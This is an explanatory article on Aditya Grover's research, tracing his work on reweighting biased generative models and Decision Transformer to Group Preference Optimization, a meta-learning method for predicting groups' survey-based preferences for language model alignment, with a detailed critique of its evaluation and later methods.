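# Aditya Grover on aligning language models to the preferences of groups

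## Who Aditya Grover is and what he worked on before

Aditya Grover is a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). He works on generative models, which learn to produce data such as images or text, and on how machines make sequences of decisions. He also co-founded Inception, a company that sells language models. He and his students and colleagues have studied how to fit a language model to the preferences of a group, which can be a country, a demographic category or a single person. Their main method, Group Preference Optimization (GPO), predicts a new group's preferences from a few of its answers. This research is part of pluralistic alignment, the effort to make AI systems serve people whose values and preferences differ.

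Grover's website lists a bachelor's degree from IIT Delhi, a PhD at Stanford under Stefano Ermon, a postdoc with Pieter Abbeel at UC Berkeley and a year as a research scientist at FAIR, Meta's AI research laboratory. He joined UCLA in 2021. In 2025 he won the Computers and Thought Award, an early-career prize from the International Joint Conferences on Artificial Intelligence. UCLA Samueli's *UCLA Computer Scientist Aditya Grover Receives Top Early Career AI Award* (2025) reproduces the citation, which credits him with "uniting deep generative models, representation learning, and reinforcement learning" and does not mention preferences. Much of his other research concerns weather and climate. According to Schmidt Sciences' *Aditya Grover*, his AI2050 fellowship supports a model for forecasting extreme weather, although UCLA describes the programme as aimed at aligning AI with human values.

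Grover founded Inception with Ermon and Volodymyr Kuleshov, who held a post at Cornell. Its products are diffusion language models. Most language models write one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, but a diffusion model starts from noisy output and refines many tokens in parallel (Constantin, 2026, *Inception's Mercury 3*). The company released Mercury 3 on October 19, 2026. According to Inception's *Diffusion at Scale*, the model generates 1,068 tokens per second and is more than 40 times the size of the first Mercury model. In November 2026 Nvidia was in advanced talks to buy the company for at least $500 million, three people with knowledge of the discussions told The Information (*Nvidia Nears Acquisition of Diffusion AI Developer for More Than $500 Million*). It is unclear whether Grover still works at the university day to day. Menlo Ventures, an investor, wrote in *From the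 Lab to the Frontier* (2026) that the three founders walked away from tenure, but UCLA Samueli's directory entry, *Aditya Grover*, still listed him as an assistant professor in September 2026.

### How a language model learns from preferences

Alignment starts with a base model, the language model to be aligned. It can produce many different answers to the same question, some much more welcome than others. To steer it toward the welcome ones, developers collect judgements by asking a person (or another AI model) which of two responses to a prompt is better, and they repeat this many thousands of times.

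Next they usually train a reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a score, r. The standard assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, ties the scores to the judgements:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the recorded choices. If the scores are equal, A wins half the time, and if A's score is about 0.85 higher, A wins 70% of the time.

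One way to use the scores is best-of-n, which samples n responses from the unchanged base model and keeps the one with the highest score. Another is reinforcement learning, which trains the model to make high-scoring responses more likely, generally with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) instead trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model.

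None of these methods can recover a distinction that is missing from the judgements. Suppose 70 annotators belong to a group that always prefers answer A, and 30 belong to a group that always prefers answer B. Pooled together, they choose A 70% of the time, so the reward model scores A 0.85 higher than B, and best-of-n picks A over B for everybody, including the 30 people who all wanted B. The pooled data would look the same if there were no groups and each of the 100 annotators picked A 70% of the time. If the two opposed groups were the same size, A and B would get equal scores, just as they would if every annotator were indifferent.

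### Reweighting a biased dataset

As a doctoral student, Grover worked on a similar problem that majorities cause in image generation. Ordinary training gives each example the same weight, so if a dataset contains few pictures of some group, the model can reduce its average error by fitting pictures of everyone else more closely.

The remedy depends on a piece of statistics that Grover, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Bias Correction of Learned Generative Models using Likelihood-Free Importance Weighting*, had applied to a narrower problem. A trained generative model produces samples whose statistics differ somewhat from those of real data. Write p(x) for the probability of an item x in the real data and q(x) for its probability under the model. For any quantity f that one wants to average,

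average of f over real data = average of (p(x)/q(x)) · f(x) over the model's samples.

The ratio p(x)/q(x) is the importance weight, which counts items more if the model produces them too rarely and less if it produces them too often. But nobody knows p, and for many image models nobody can compute q either.

Grover and colleagues get the missing ratio from a classifier trained to tell real items from generated ones. For each item, it returns c(x), the probability that the item is real. With equal numbers of both kinds, a perfect classifier would return c = p/(p + q), so p/q = c/(1 − c). An item with a probability of 0.8 therefore gets a weight of 0.8/0.2 = 4 and counts as four items. A probability of 0.5 gives a weight of 1, and 0.2 gives a quarter. When the two sets differ in size, the formula is multiplied by γ, the number of generated items divided by the number of real ones.

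Real classifiers are imperfect, so the method reduces bias but doesn't remove it. Generated images also tend to contain small artefacts. A classifier can use these to identify images as fake with near certainty, which pushes their weights toward zero and leaves the average dependent on the few images with larger weights. One safeguard Grover and colleagues propose is to flatten the weights by raising them to a power between 0 and 1. With a power of one half, a weight of 4 becomes 2.

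On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, the weights cut the bias in common quality measures by 23.35% for one image model and 13.48% for another. When used to evaluate decision rules from old data, the weights halved the error on three simulated control tasks. Accuracy rose only slightly, from 66.03% to 68.18%, when the team used generated images as extra training data for recognising handwritten characters. The paper also describes a way to draw better samples by generating a batch and keeping one item with probability proportional to its weight. This is similar to best-of-n, except that best-of-n always keeps the top-scoring item.

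Choi, Grover and colleagues (2019) applied the same classifier to a different pair of datasets in *Fair Generative Modeling via Weak Supervision*, which appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2020. One dataset is large and biased, and the other, the reference set, is smaller and carefully built to be representative. Neither needs labels for gender, race or anything else. The classifier learns to tell the two sets apart, and its output determines a weight for each example in the biased set, while reference examples keep a weight of 1. The generative model then trains on both sets.

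The experiments used CelebA, a dataset of faces with 40 labelled attributes. In the most skewed setting, the biased set was 90% female and the reference set was half female. If photographs of men look alike in the two sets, and likewise photographs of women, the ideal weight in the biased set is 0.5/0.1 = 5 for a man's photograph and 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, for a woman's. Among 1,000 photographs from the biased set, the 100 men then count as 500, and so do the 900 women. The classifier had to estimate these weights without seeing gender labels, and on average it gave weights above 1 to the underrepresented faces and below 1 to the rest.

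Choi and colleagues measured bias by comparing each subgroup's share of the generated faces with its share of the reference set. Compared with weighting all examples equally, reweighting reduced the discrepancy by 49.3% on average in the 90% setting, by 23.9% where the biased set was 80% female, and by 32.5% in a setting that combined gender with black hair. In the 90% setting, a separate gender classifier labelled 52 of 100 faces from the reweighted model as female and 48 as male. Training on the reference set alone produced no recognisable faces. Reweighting slightly reduced image quality.

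Reweighting had a smaller advantage over a simpler method, in which Choi and colleagues trained a model on images labeled by the dataset they came from. Users could then use the label to request images like those in the reference set. Reweighting beat this conditional model by 25.0% in the 90% setting but by only 4.4% in the setting with two attributes.

The team acknowledges that a classifier that is accurate on photographs can still misclassify generated faces, and that they did not use human judges. The model now produces more men, the minority group, but they vary less from one another because it learned from few photographs of men. A weight of 5 makes one photograph count five times but adds no new face. The procedure uses the reference set as its definition of fair, and whoever runs it chooses that set.

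### Decision Transformer

The conditional model in the CelebA experiments received the desired result as an input. *Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021) used the same technique to choose actions. Grover, then at Facebook AI Research, was the fifth of its nine authors.

Their setting is offline reinforcement learning, where an agent has to learn good behaviour from a fixed set of recorded episodes, without trying anything out. Each episode is a series of states (what the agent observes), actions and rewards, and the sum of the rewards is the return. The usual approach, temporal-difference learning, estimates each state's value from the estimated value of the next state. Errors in these estimates can compound, particularly for actions that rarely appear in the recordings.

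Chen and colleagues drop the value estimates and treat an episode as a sentence to complete. They put a return-to-go before each state, which is the sum of all rewards from that moment to the end of the episode. If an episode has rewards of 1, 0 and 2, the returns-to-go are 3, 2 and 2. The sequence then repeats in the order return-to-go, state, action. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, learns to predict each action from what precedes it.

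At test time the user sets the first return-to-go. If it is 3, the model produces the kind of action that came before a return of 3 in the recordings. If that action earns 1, the system subtracts it, and the next return-to-go is 2. The same trained model can play well or badly depending on the number it receives, and on several tasks its returns followed the requested ones closely.

The team mainly compared the new method with Conservative Q-Learning (CQL), the strongest temporal-difference method for such data at the time. They also tested plain imitation of the best recorded episodes, to check whether the new method did more than copy them.

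| Task | Decision Transformer | CQL | Imitating the best episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout (Atari) | 267.5 | 211.1 | 28.5 |
| Qbert (Atari) | 15.4 | 104.2 | 6.6 |
| Pong (Atari) | 106.1 | 111.9 | 2.5 |
| Seaquest (Atari) | 2.5 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| Simulated robot control, average | 56.1 | 43.5 | 56.7 |
| Key-to-Door, 10,000 random episodes | 94.6% | 13.3% | 95.1% |

A score of 100 matches a professional player on the Atari games and an expert policy on the control tasks. "Best" means the top 10% of the data, except in Key-to-Door, where it means the successful episodes. In that task, the agent must pick up a key in one room to earn a reward two rooms later, and CQL could not propagate credit back that far.

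In the table, Decision Transformer does not consistently beat methods that estimate value. It lost badly on Qbert, and its Breakout score varied by 97.5 points across three training runs. On the control tasks, where data were plentiful, imitating the top 10% of recordings did just as well (the eight individual Decision Transformer scores average 54.9, not the printed 56.1). Its advantage over imitation is clear only on Atari, where the team used 1% of the available recordings and discarding nine-tenths of that 1% left too little to learn from. Chen and colleagues fairly point out that imitation requires choosing the right percentage by testing in the environment, which offline learning is supposed to avoid.

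### Luck, and the replies

A return of 3 in the recordings may be due as much to chance as to the action. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) shows this with a small gambling game. The recordings contain three actions in equal numbers. One always returns 1. Another is a gamble that sometimes returns 1 but loses 2.5 on average. Of the episodes that returned 1, two-thirds used the safe action and one-third were winning gambles. A model asked for a return of 1 copies this mixture, so it gambles a third of the time and earns (2/3 × 1) + (1/3 × −2.5), or about −0.17, on average. The episodes it copies leave out every failed gamble. More data would not help, because the mixture would stay the same.

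The problem doesn't show up on the Atari and robot-control benchmarks because they involve little or no randomness, so an action sequence that worked once will generally work again. Paster and colleagues therefore built tasks with randomness and developed a remedy, ESPER. It sorts episodes into clusters so that knowing the cluster does not help predict what the environment will do next, then labels each episode with the average return of its cluster. In the gambling game, all the gambles can fall into one cluster with an average of −2.5, so a request for 1 leads to the safe action. Out of a maximum of 1.0, ESPER scored 1.0 on the gambling game, 0.99 on Connect Four against a random opponent and 0.81 on the puzzle game 2048. Conditioning on the plain return scored −0.02, 0.8 and 0.57. CQL also solved the gambling game, which shows that the weakness is specific to return conditioning and does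 not apply to offline learning in general.

Chen and colleagues had partly anticipated this. In their conclusion, they proposed conditioning on a distribution of returns in environments that involve chance, but they did not test the idea. *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* (2022) later concluded that the approach is unlikely to be a general solution alone but has promise in deterministic settings with high-quality data. *Dichotomy of Control* (2022) also criticizes ESPER, because its clusters can still carry information about chance events that the agent cannot reproduce. The method it proposes instead conditions on a learned summary of the future and is meant to separate what the agent controls from what it does not.

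*Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026), the most favourable reply, traces the failures to a mismatch between the definition of success and the quantity to be maximised. In the gambling game, success means a payment of exactly 1, which ignores the size of the loss when a gamble fails. The paper shows that when the two match, conditioning on success yields a cautious improvement on the recorded behaviour, and the risk becomes one of improving too little where actions have little influence. This explains the objection more than it refutes it, because a user who asks for a high return in a random environment still gets the bad gamble.

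*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls trajectory stitching the central limitation, and textbooks no longer list randomness as the first complaint. Suppose one recorded episode reaches a crossroads quickly and then wanders, while another arrives late and finishes quickly. The best route joins the first half of one to the second half of the other. Temporal-difference learning can find this route because it assigns the crossroads the same value however an episode got there. But no recorded episode had the combined route's return, so a request for that return matches nothing in the data. Variants such as QDT and Elastic DT try to fix this.

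Decision Transformer normally takes the last 30 to 50 steps of an episode as input. In a smaller experiment in the 2021 paper, Chen and colleagues gave it only the current step, and its Breakout score fell from 267.5 to 73.9. They conjecture that earlier steps help the network work out which of many players produced the recording, and so what that player would do next. GPO uses a transformer in a similar way, with a few of a group's answers in place of a player's earlier moves. Similarly, in the fair-generation work, a small sample defines the target and the model learns mostly from a much larger body of data from elsewhere. These similarities in method do not establish that one paper led to another.

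## Group Preference Optimization: learning a group's preferences from a few answers

Developers would need a large set of judgements from each country and demographic category to fit a language model to all of them by the usual methods. In *Group Preference Optimization*, Zhao, Dang and Grover (2023) instead proposed training one small network by meta-learning, which means training on many tasks (here, groups) so that a new one takes only a few examples to learn.

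The paper defines a group as any collection of agents with preferences. Each group has a dataset of pairs (x, y). The x is an embedding, a list of numbers that a model uses to represent text, of a question followed by one possible answer. The y is the group's preference for that answer, which in the main experiments is the share of the group that chose it in a survey. Suppose a survey asks how worried people are about climate change and offers four answers, from "very" to "not at all". If 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of a group choose them, the question contributes four pairs, with y values of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Another group that takes the same survey has the same x values but its own y values.

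Several other methods have "group" in their names but work differently, and some don't mean groups of people. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, by Ramesh, Hu and colleagues, also deals with groups of people, but its method trains the language model itself. It adds the group's identity to the prompt and optimises for whichever group the model serves worst. The method's abbreviation, GRPO, also stands for Group Relative Policy Optimization, a reinforcement learning method that Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* presents as a way to improve mathematical reasoning. There, a group is a batch of responses that the model generates for one prompt, and the method rates each response against the batch's average. A group can be as small as two responses, as in *It Takes Two* by Wu, Ma and colleagues. "Group-wise" in *GroupDPO* (2026) also refers to several responses to one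 prompt, regardless of who judges them.

### How GPO learns

Before training starts, the base model converts every combination of question and answer into an embedding. Training then repeats four steps:

1. Pick one of the training groups at random.
2. Split its pairs at random into context points and target points, keeping all the answers to any one question on the same side.
3. Give the network the context points in full and the target points without their y values, and have it predict the missing values.
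4. Adjust the network's parameters to make the true values more likely.

The number of context points, m, changes from round to round (between 10 and 100 in the experiments), so the network gets practice with both little and plentiful information. Written as a formula, training maximises

L(θ) = average over g and m of Σ log p_θ(y_i | x_i, context)

Here g is the training group, θ stands for the network's parameters, the context is the m known pairs, and the sum runs over the target points. Each term is the log of the probability the network gives the true value. In their algorithm listing, Zhao and colleagues write that the update should "minimize" L, but that would make the true answers less likely, so they must mean the negative of L.

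The sum treats the targets as independent given the context. Zhao and colleagues also tried versions that modelled dependencies between targets but saw no noticeable improvement. A final softmax step converts the network's outputs for a question into positive numbers that add up to 1.

For a new group, the network takes the group's few answers as context and predicts the rest, with no change to its parameters. The base model only supplies embeddings and also stays fixed. The predictions could in principle replace a reward model in best-of-n or reinforcement learning, but the experiments test only the predictions.

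### The design of the network

GPO's network follows Transformer Neural Processes, a meta-learning method that Tung Nguyen and Grover published in 2022. An ordinary transformer adds a positional encoding to each token to record its place in the sequence. Survey answers have no natural order, so GPO omits these encodings, and shuffling the context does not change the prediction. Without positions, a transformer that received x and y as separate tokens could not match each y to its x, so GPO joins each pair into a single token. In target tokens, a 0 takes the place of the unknown y.

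Transformers use attention, in which each token draws information from other tokens. In GPO, context tokens attend to one another, while a target token attends only to the context. A prediction about gun laws therefore depends on the answers the group has already given, but not on the other questions being predicted.

Embeddings also save space, because a question and its answer together take up one token, however long they are. The network is small, with six layers and four attention heads.

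### The alignment score

Zhao and colleagues measure success with an alignment score, which compares the predicted distribution of answers with the real one and equals 1 for a perfect match. For a question with N ordered answers, not counting refusals, it is

score = 1 − W / (N − 1)

and the overall score is the average across questions. W is the Wasserstein distance, the least movement needed to turn one distribution into the other, where shifting the whole group by one answer costs 1. N − 1 is the largest value it can take.

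W is the sum of the gaps between the two distributions' running totals. In the climate example, the real shares of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% have running totals of 0.40, 0.70, 0.90 and 1. A prediction of 25% for every answer has totals of 0.25, 0.50, 0.75 and 1. The gaps are 0.15, 0.20, 0.15 and 0, so W is 0.5 and the score is 1 − 0.5/3, or about 0.83. A guess that contains no information about the group can therefore still score above 0.8.

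*Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data* (Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues, 2025) gives some idea of the useful range of scores on the US survey questions that GPO uses. A uniform guess was on average 0.178 away from the real answers, and a random resample of the group's respondents was 0.031 away. The printed formula omits the division by N − 1, but the researchers probably applied it, because the distances are so small. If so, a uniform guess scores about 0.82, and sampling noise alone would limit even an excellent predictor to about 0.97.

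The international questions often have answers with no order, so their score is 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon distance, which compares each distribution with the average of the two. The uniform guess in the climate example also scores about 0.8 on this measure.

### The experiments

The US data come from OpinionQA, a set of questions from Pew Research Center surveys. Zhao and colleagues used 500 questions on which groups often disagree, and 22 groups defined by region, education, gender, ideology, income, party, race or religion. One respondent can belong to as many as eight of these groups. The international data come from GlobalOpinionQA, which draws on Pew's Global Attitudes surveys and the World Values Survey. To save computation, the team used only 14 of its 138 countries, including Nigeria, Egypt, Japan and New Zealand, with 2,554 questions.

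The team trained on 40%, 60% or 80% of the groups and tested on the rest, with three random seeds. At 80%, only about four US groups or three countries were left for testing. Because the team split the data by group and not by person, many members of a held-out US group also contributed to the training data under another label, as Republican women do when Republicans are held out but women are not.

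The experiments used two base models, both far weaker than today's. Alpaca-7B is a version of Meta's Llama trained to follow instructions, and Llama2-13B-chat had further training on more than a million human preferences about helpfulness and safety. Methods that used a group's answers received 15 samples with Alpaca and 20 with Llama2. A sample here is probably a whole question with the percentage of the group that chose each answer, because that is what the prompts contain. "Few-shot" therefore refers to the number of questions, and somebody still has to survey the group to get the percentages.

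| Method | Information about the tested group | Training on other groups' answers |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform guess | None | No |
| Base model | None | No |
| Steered model | A description of the group in the prompt | No |
| Few-shot prompt | The samples, as text in the prompt | No |
| Fine-tuning per group | The samples, used to train the base model further | No |
| Reward model per group | The samples, used to train the base model with an added scoring layer | No |
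| In-context fine-tuning | The samples, as text in the prompt | Yes, the base model |
| GPO | The samples, as embeddings | Yes, a separate small network |

For the steered model, the team tried three ways of describing the group and reported the best result. They gave the model a question about the person's background along with the answer, a short first-person biography, or an instruction to answer as if it belonged to the group.

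On the US data, GPO's alignment score was 7.1% higher than that of in-context fine-tuning, the next best method. On the international data, it was 8.4% higher than the runner-up's. Both figures are averages over the two base models and the three splits. In-context fine-tuning also took about 4.7 times as long to train as GPO. The gain on the US data is larger than 7.1% may sound. With Alpaca's embeddings, GPO scored between 0.92 and 0.95. A runner-up about 7% lower would be near 0.87, so GPO removed roughly half of the remaining distance to a perfect score.

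The other methods did poorly. On the US questions, Alpaca without any information about the group scored about the same as a uniform guess, and Llama scored lower. Zhao and colleagues suspect that safety training pushes Llama towards the answer that looks least harmful. Adding a group's answers to the prompt lowered scores below those of the base model without them, possibly because the format was unfamiliar. Fine-tuning a model for each group beat the prompting methods. The reward models did worse than the fine-tuned models, perhaps because they overfit to so few samples.

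The team also varied the number of samples for one country, Nigeria, using Llama. GPO improved with fewer than 10 samples, whereas few-shot prompting levelled off as the team added more, and the fine-tuned and reward models improved slowly.

Another experiment treated individual people as groups. The team picked 100 respondents from each of 15 Pew surveys on different topics, with 30 answers from each person, and trained GPO on 40% of the people. For each of the others, the team gave GPO 12 answers and had it predict the remaining 18. An individual picks one answer instead of having a distribution, so the team measured how often each method's top answer matched the person's. GPO did best across the 15 topics, but no method reached 70%. Fine-tuning and reward models need separate training for every person, so the team tried them only on the survey about guns.

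### Variations on the method

Zhao and colleagues changed parts of GPO to see which ones mattered. The columns below give the share of groups used for training, and all four rows use Alpaca.

| Data | Version | 40% | 60% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countries | GPO | 0.798 | 0.820 | 0.799 |
| Countries | Standard transformer | 0.780 | 0.782 | 0.772 |
| US groups | GPO | 0.920 | 0.926 | 0.946 |
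| US groups | GPO with a description of the group | 0.900 | 0.916 | 0.926 |

The standard transformer kept the joined tokens but had positional encodings and predicted the targets one after another, each with access to the earlier predictions. It scored 0.018 to 0.038 lower. The caption for these scores mentions both GlobalOpinionQA and OpinionQA, but they must belong to GlobalOpinionQA, since they are near 0.8 and GPO scores above 0.9 on OpinionQA with the same base model. The team reports that GPO improved as the number of training groups grew. It did on the US data, but on the country data it scored almost the same when trained on 80% of the countries as on 40%.

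More surprisingly, the last row shows that scores fell in all three splits, from 0.946 to 0.926 in the largest, when the network received an embedding of the group's description in addition to the group's answers. Zhao and colleagues suggest that GPO lacks the general knowledge needed to make sense of such a description. The network was trained on at most 18 group descriptions, so it has little basis for interpreting a new one.

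How the embeddings were made mattered more. Averaging the base model's representations of all the tokens in a question and answer gave 0.946, while using only the last token's gave 0.903. Combining the two gave 0.942.

### Had GPO already seen the test questions?

GPO was tested on groups it had not seen in training, but almost certainly on questions it had seen. Zhao and colleagues build each group's dataset from all the questions in the survey, and each round of training draws its targets at random from that dataset. They describe holding out groups but not questions, and the README for their code has no step for splitting questions. Srewa, Zhao (a different Zhao) and Elmalaki (2025), who retrained GPO for a comparison in *PluralLLM*, also describe only a split of groups. When GPO predicted how Hindus would answer a question, it had probably already been trained on the same question with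 the answers of Democrats, Protestants and college graduates.

In-context fine-tuning probably had the same advantage, because it also learned from other groups' answers and Zhao and colleagues describe no held-out questions for it. GPO's 7.1% lead over it therefore comes from a reasonably fair comparison. The other six methods had no access to other groups' answers, so GPO's lead over them reflects both what it learned from the new group's samples and what it had already learned about how people answer each question.

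Using other groups' answers is legitimate if the aim is to predict how one more country would fill in a questionnaire that others have completed. But the results do not show how well GPO handles new questions, which may be harder. *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations* (2025) reports that language models fine-tuned on survey data had particular trouble with questions absent from their training. Suh and colleagues fine-tuned language models on 3,229 other Pew questions and tested them on OpinionQA, so the questions were new but most of the test used familiar groups. Their best model had an average distance of 0.094. GPO's score of 0.946 corresponds to a distance of 0.054, for new groups and familiar questions, with 15 samples from each group.

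Zhao and colleagues did not compare GPO with a simple baseline that predicts the average of the training groups' answers to each question. This comparison would have helped to separate the two sources of information. They do argue that GPO goes beyond the dataset's overall tendencies, and as evidence they show its predictions for six groups on a question about climate change. Their chart gives every percentage, so readers can calculate the alignment scores and try a version of the missing baseline that predicts each group's answers by averaging the real answers of the other five.

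| Group | "Very worried" in the survey | "Very worried" according to GPO | GPO's score | Steered Alpaca's score | Score of the other five groups' average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| College graduates | 45.4% | 44.7% | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Less than high school | 39.9% | 37.8% | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Hindu | 65.5% | 77.1% | 0.95 | 0.72 | 0.90 |
| Jewish | 48.0% | 26.2% | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| Liberal | 68.6% | 50.3% | 0.87 | 0.72 | 0.87 |
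| Asian | 55.4% | 52.3% | 0.96 | 0.79 | 0.98 |
| Average | | | 0.93 | 0.81 | 0.92 |

GPO's predictions clearly differ between groups. It receives no group label, so only the samples can explain why it predicts 77.1% for Hindus and 37.8% for people who did not finish high school. Its prediction sometimes moves in the wrong direction, as with Jewish respondents, where even the steered Llama did better (0.90). Overall, the average of the other groups does nearly as well as GPO without using any answers from the group being predicted. This comparison covers only one question and six groups that the team selected, so the result may not hold across all 500 questions. But GPO's large lead over the steered model on this question is not evidence that the 15 samples produced that lead, because the simple average leads by almost as much.

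## Whether predicting a group's survey answers aligns a model with the group

Zhao and colleagues present GPO as a way to steer a language model to a group's preferences, but they tested only whether a small network can predict a group's survey answers from a few of its other answers. Concluding that good predictions lead to an aligned model requires three assumptions they did not test: that survey answers express what the group wants from a language model, that a network that predicts those answers can shape what the model writes, and that the resulting text serves the group's members.

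### Survey answers as preferences

Developers usually collect judgements of a model's responses, but survey respondents report their own views without seeing any responses. GPO treats these views as preferences about what a model should write. But someone who is very worried about climate change may still want a chatbot that lays out the evidence without expressing worry.

How much this matters depends on the question. One of the paper's examples asks whether legal same-sex marriage is good or bad for society. This is a question of values, so a group's answers might reasonably influence how a model discusses the subject with members of that group. Another example asks how much higher taxes on the wealthiest Americans would reduce economic inequality, which is largely a question about economics. A model that matched a group's answers here would repeat the group's beliefs about cause and effect,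 even if they are wrong. A third asks how satisfied people are with the way democracy is working in their country, which a language model can't answer for itself because it has no country.

Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that surveys are imperfect and may not represent a whole group. GPO cannot correct for this, and a method that reproduced a skewed sample exactly would get a perfect alignment score. Grover's earlier reweighting method used a trusted reference dataset to correct skew, but GPO has only the survey itself as a reference.

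All the data are also in English, including the answers from Japan, Egypt and Brazil. The team warns that using English may significantly affect the scores, especially for groups whose members are not native speakers. The results for these countries therefore give little indication of how well GPO would work in Japanese, Arabic or Portuguese.

Even perfect data would describe the group better than it described individual members. In the earlier climate example, 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of a group chose the four answers, so the chance that two randomly chosen members gave the same answer is 0.4² + 0.3² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.30. A prediction can therefore get a perfect score for a group whose members disagree 70% of the time. GPO also has no rule for someone who belongs to several groups, such as a Hindu college graduate, when those groups answer differently. Because opinions vary within demographic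 groups, Zhao and colleagues also tested GPO on individuals, with less success.

The group data also do not show how members' opinions on different questions are related. Suppose two questions each split a group evenly. The members may form two camps that disagree about both, or their answers to one question may be unrelated to their answers to the other. The recorded shares are the same in both cases. This does not affect the alignment score, which is based on each question separately. But a long written reply usually touches on several questions, and the shares do not show which combinations of views anyone in the group holds.

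### Overton, steerable and distributional pluralism

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen et al., 2024) distinguishes three ways for a model to accommodate disagreement. Under Overton pluralism, a model asked the climate question describes the whole range of reasonable views in one reply. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of opinions that a society treats as acceptable. Under steerable pluralism, the model can take on a particular perspective on request, such as a worried college graduate's. Under distributional pluralism, the model gives one view at a time, but over many replies its answers have the same spread as a chosen population's. For the group in the example, 40% of the replies would be "very worried".

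GPO is designed to combine steerable and distributional pluralism. The sample of answers steers it to a group, and its alignment score is higher the more closely it matches the spread of opinion inside that group. This suits a researcher who wants a rough substitute for a survey, but is less suited to a chatbot. A user who asks a chatbot once gets one answer drawn from that spread, so a tenth of users would be told "not at all worried" purely by chance.

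GPO's predictions could also help a model write an Overton reply, since they show roughly how common each view is. Somebody would still have to decide which views are reasonable, because popular views aren't always reasonable.

### From predicted answers to written text

GPO's base model generates no replies in the experiments, and Zhao and colleagues leave testing the method on longer responses to future work.

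"Group Preference Optimization" describes how GPO could be used to choose a model's responses for a group. In one version, members of each group compare two responses to the same prompt, and GPO learns to predict which of two new responses a group would prefer. To answer a prompt, the base model writes n responses, GPO predicts the winner of every pair, and the user receives the response with the most wins. This takes n(n − 1)/2 predictions, so 4 responses need 6 and 16 need 120. In another version, people rate single responses, for example from 1 to 7. GPO predicts the rating of each new response and best-of-n selection keeps the highest, so 16 responses need only 16 predictions.

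Both versions require a second network to run alongside the language model. Where this is inconvenient, Zhao and colleagues propose using GPO as the reward model for Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm. This would remove much of GPO's appeal, because PPO would normally have to retrain the language model for each group.

The team tested none of these proposals, all of which would need new training data. Pollsters have already asked many groups multiple-choice questions, but someone would still have to ask many groups to judge many open-ended responses.

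Even perfect predictions could produce text that matches the group badly. Suppose GPO predicts the four climate shares exactly, and a developer uses them as the scores in best-of-n. With enough samples, at least one response will express great worry, and best-of-n will always select such a response. The output is then 100% "very worried", whereas the group's answers are 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%. The gaps between the running totals are 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 and 0, for a total distance of 1 and an alignment score of 1 − 1/3, or about 0.67. A uniform guess scored 0.83 on the same question.

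Importance weighting, from Grover's 2019 work on generative models, would avoid this. If 80% of the base model's replies are "very worried" but only 40% of the group gives that answer, each such reply gets a weight of 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. Sampling replies in proportion to their weights then matches the group's distribution of answers, provided the base model sometimes expresses each view and there is a way to sort free text into the survey's categories. Zhao and colleagues cite this technique as an existing way to rerank responses, but for open-ended text they propose using best-of-n and PPO.

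### What later methods tested

PluralLLM, the closest successor to GPO, uses the same network but leaves each group's data with the group. Srewa and colleagues train it by federated learning. Each group trains its own copy of the network and sends only the updated parameters to a server. The server averages the copies, giving more weight to groups with more data, and returns the result for the next round. They compared PluralLLM with ordinary GPO on Pew's international surveys, using Alpaca's embeddings and training on 60% of the groups. On the remaining groups, PluralLLM's alignment score was about 4% higher.

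Srewa and colleagues also report that PluralLLM converged 46% faster than GPO, in 634 rounds compared with 1,180 epochs. But each group makes six training passes in a round and only one in an epoch, so PluralLLM needed 3,804 passes per group, more than three times as many as GPO. The extra training may account for some of its higher score.

The two versions were about equally fair, according to an index equal to 1/(1 + v²), where v is the standard deviation of the groups' alignment scores divided by their mean. This index is not very sensitive. It is still 0.99 when the standard deviation is a tenth of the mean, a spread that could leave some groups clearly worse off. The scheme also protects privacy less than it seems to, because each participant is a whole group and somebody still has to gather the members' answers before training starts.

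Like GPO, PluralLLM predicts survey answers, and Srewa and colleagues leave its use in training language models to future work. *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* does train language models with PPO, on question-answering tasks. It compares ways to combine several groups' preferences: taking the minimum, the maximum or the average, or adjusting each group's weight according to how well the model has matched that group so far. The adjustable weights consistently gave the fairest results, with competitive alignment scores. GPO doesn't need to combine preferences, because it predicts each group's separately.

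GPO also depends on someone defining the groups in advance. *PAL* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) removes this requirement with a reward model that learns a small number of prototypes, or typical patterns of preference, from many people's comparisons. It represents each person as a weighted mixture of prototypes, such as 70% one and 30% another. When a new person arrives, the prototypes stay fixed and the model learns only the weights from that person's judgements.

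The main test on text used comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. The table shows how often each method predicted the preferred summary. PAL had 10 judgements from each new person.

| Method | People in the training data | New people |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 58.9% | 55.4% |
| Personalised DPO, fitted to individuals | 91.0% | 55.3% |
| PAL | 92.8% | 91.6% |

PAL's result for new people is far better than the others, but the preferences were artificial. In this version of the dataset, a majority always prefers the longer summary and a minority always prefers the shorter one. PAL used two prototypes and had to classify each new person as one of two types, which in principle takes a single comparison. Its advantage was much smaller on Pick-a-Pic, a dataset of human choices between generated images, where it was 2.5% more accurate than the best earlier method. Like GPO, PAL mainly predicts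 judgements, although its developers also suggest using it with best-of-n or PPO.

In *FSPO*, Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2026) asked real people about text that a personalised model had written. The team, which includes Grover's co-founder Stefano Ermon, points out that nobody had validated GPO and similar methods on open-ended tasks.

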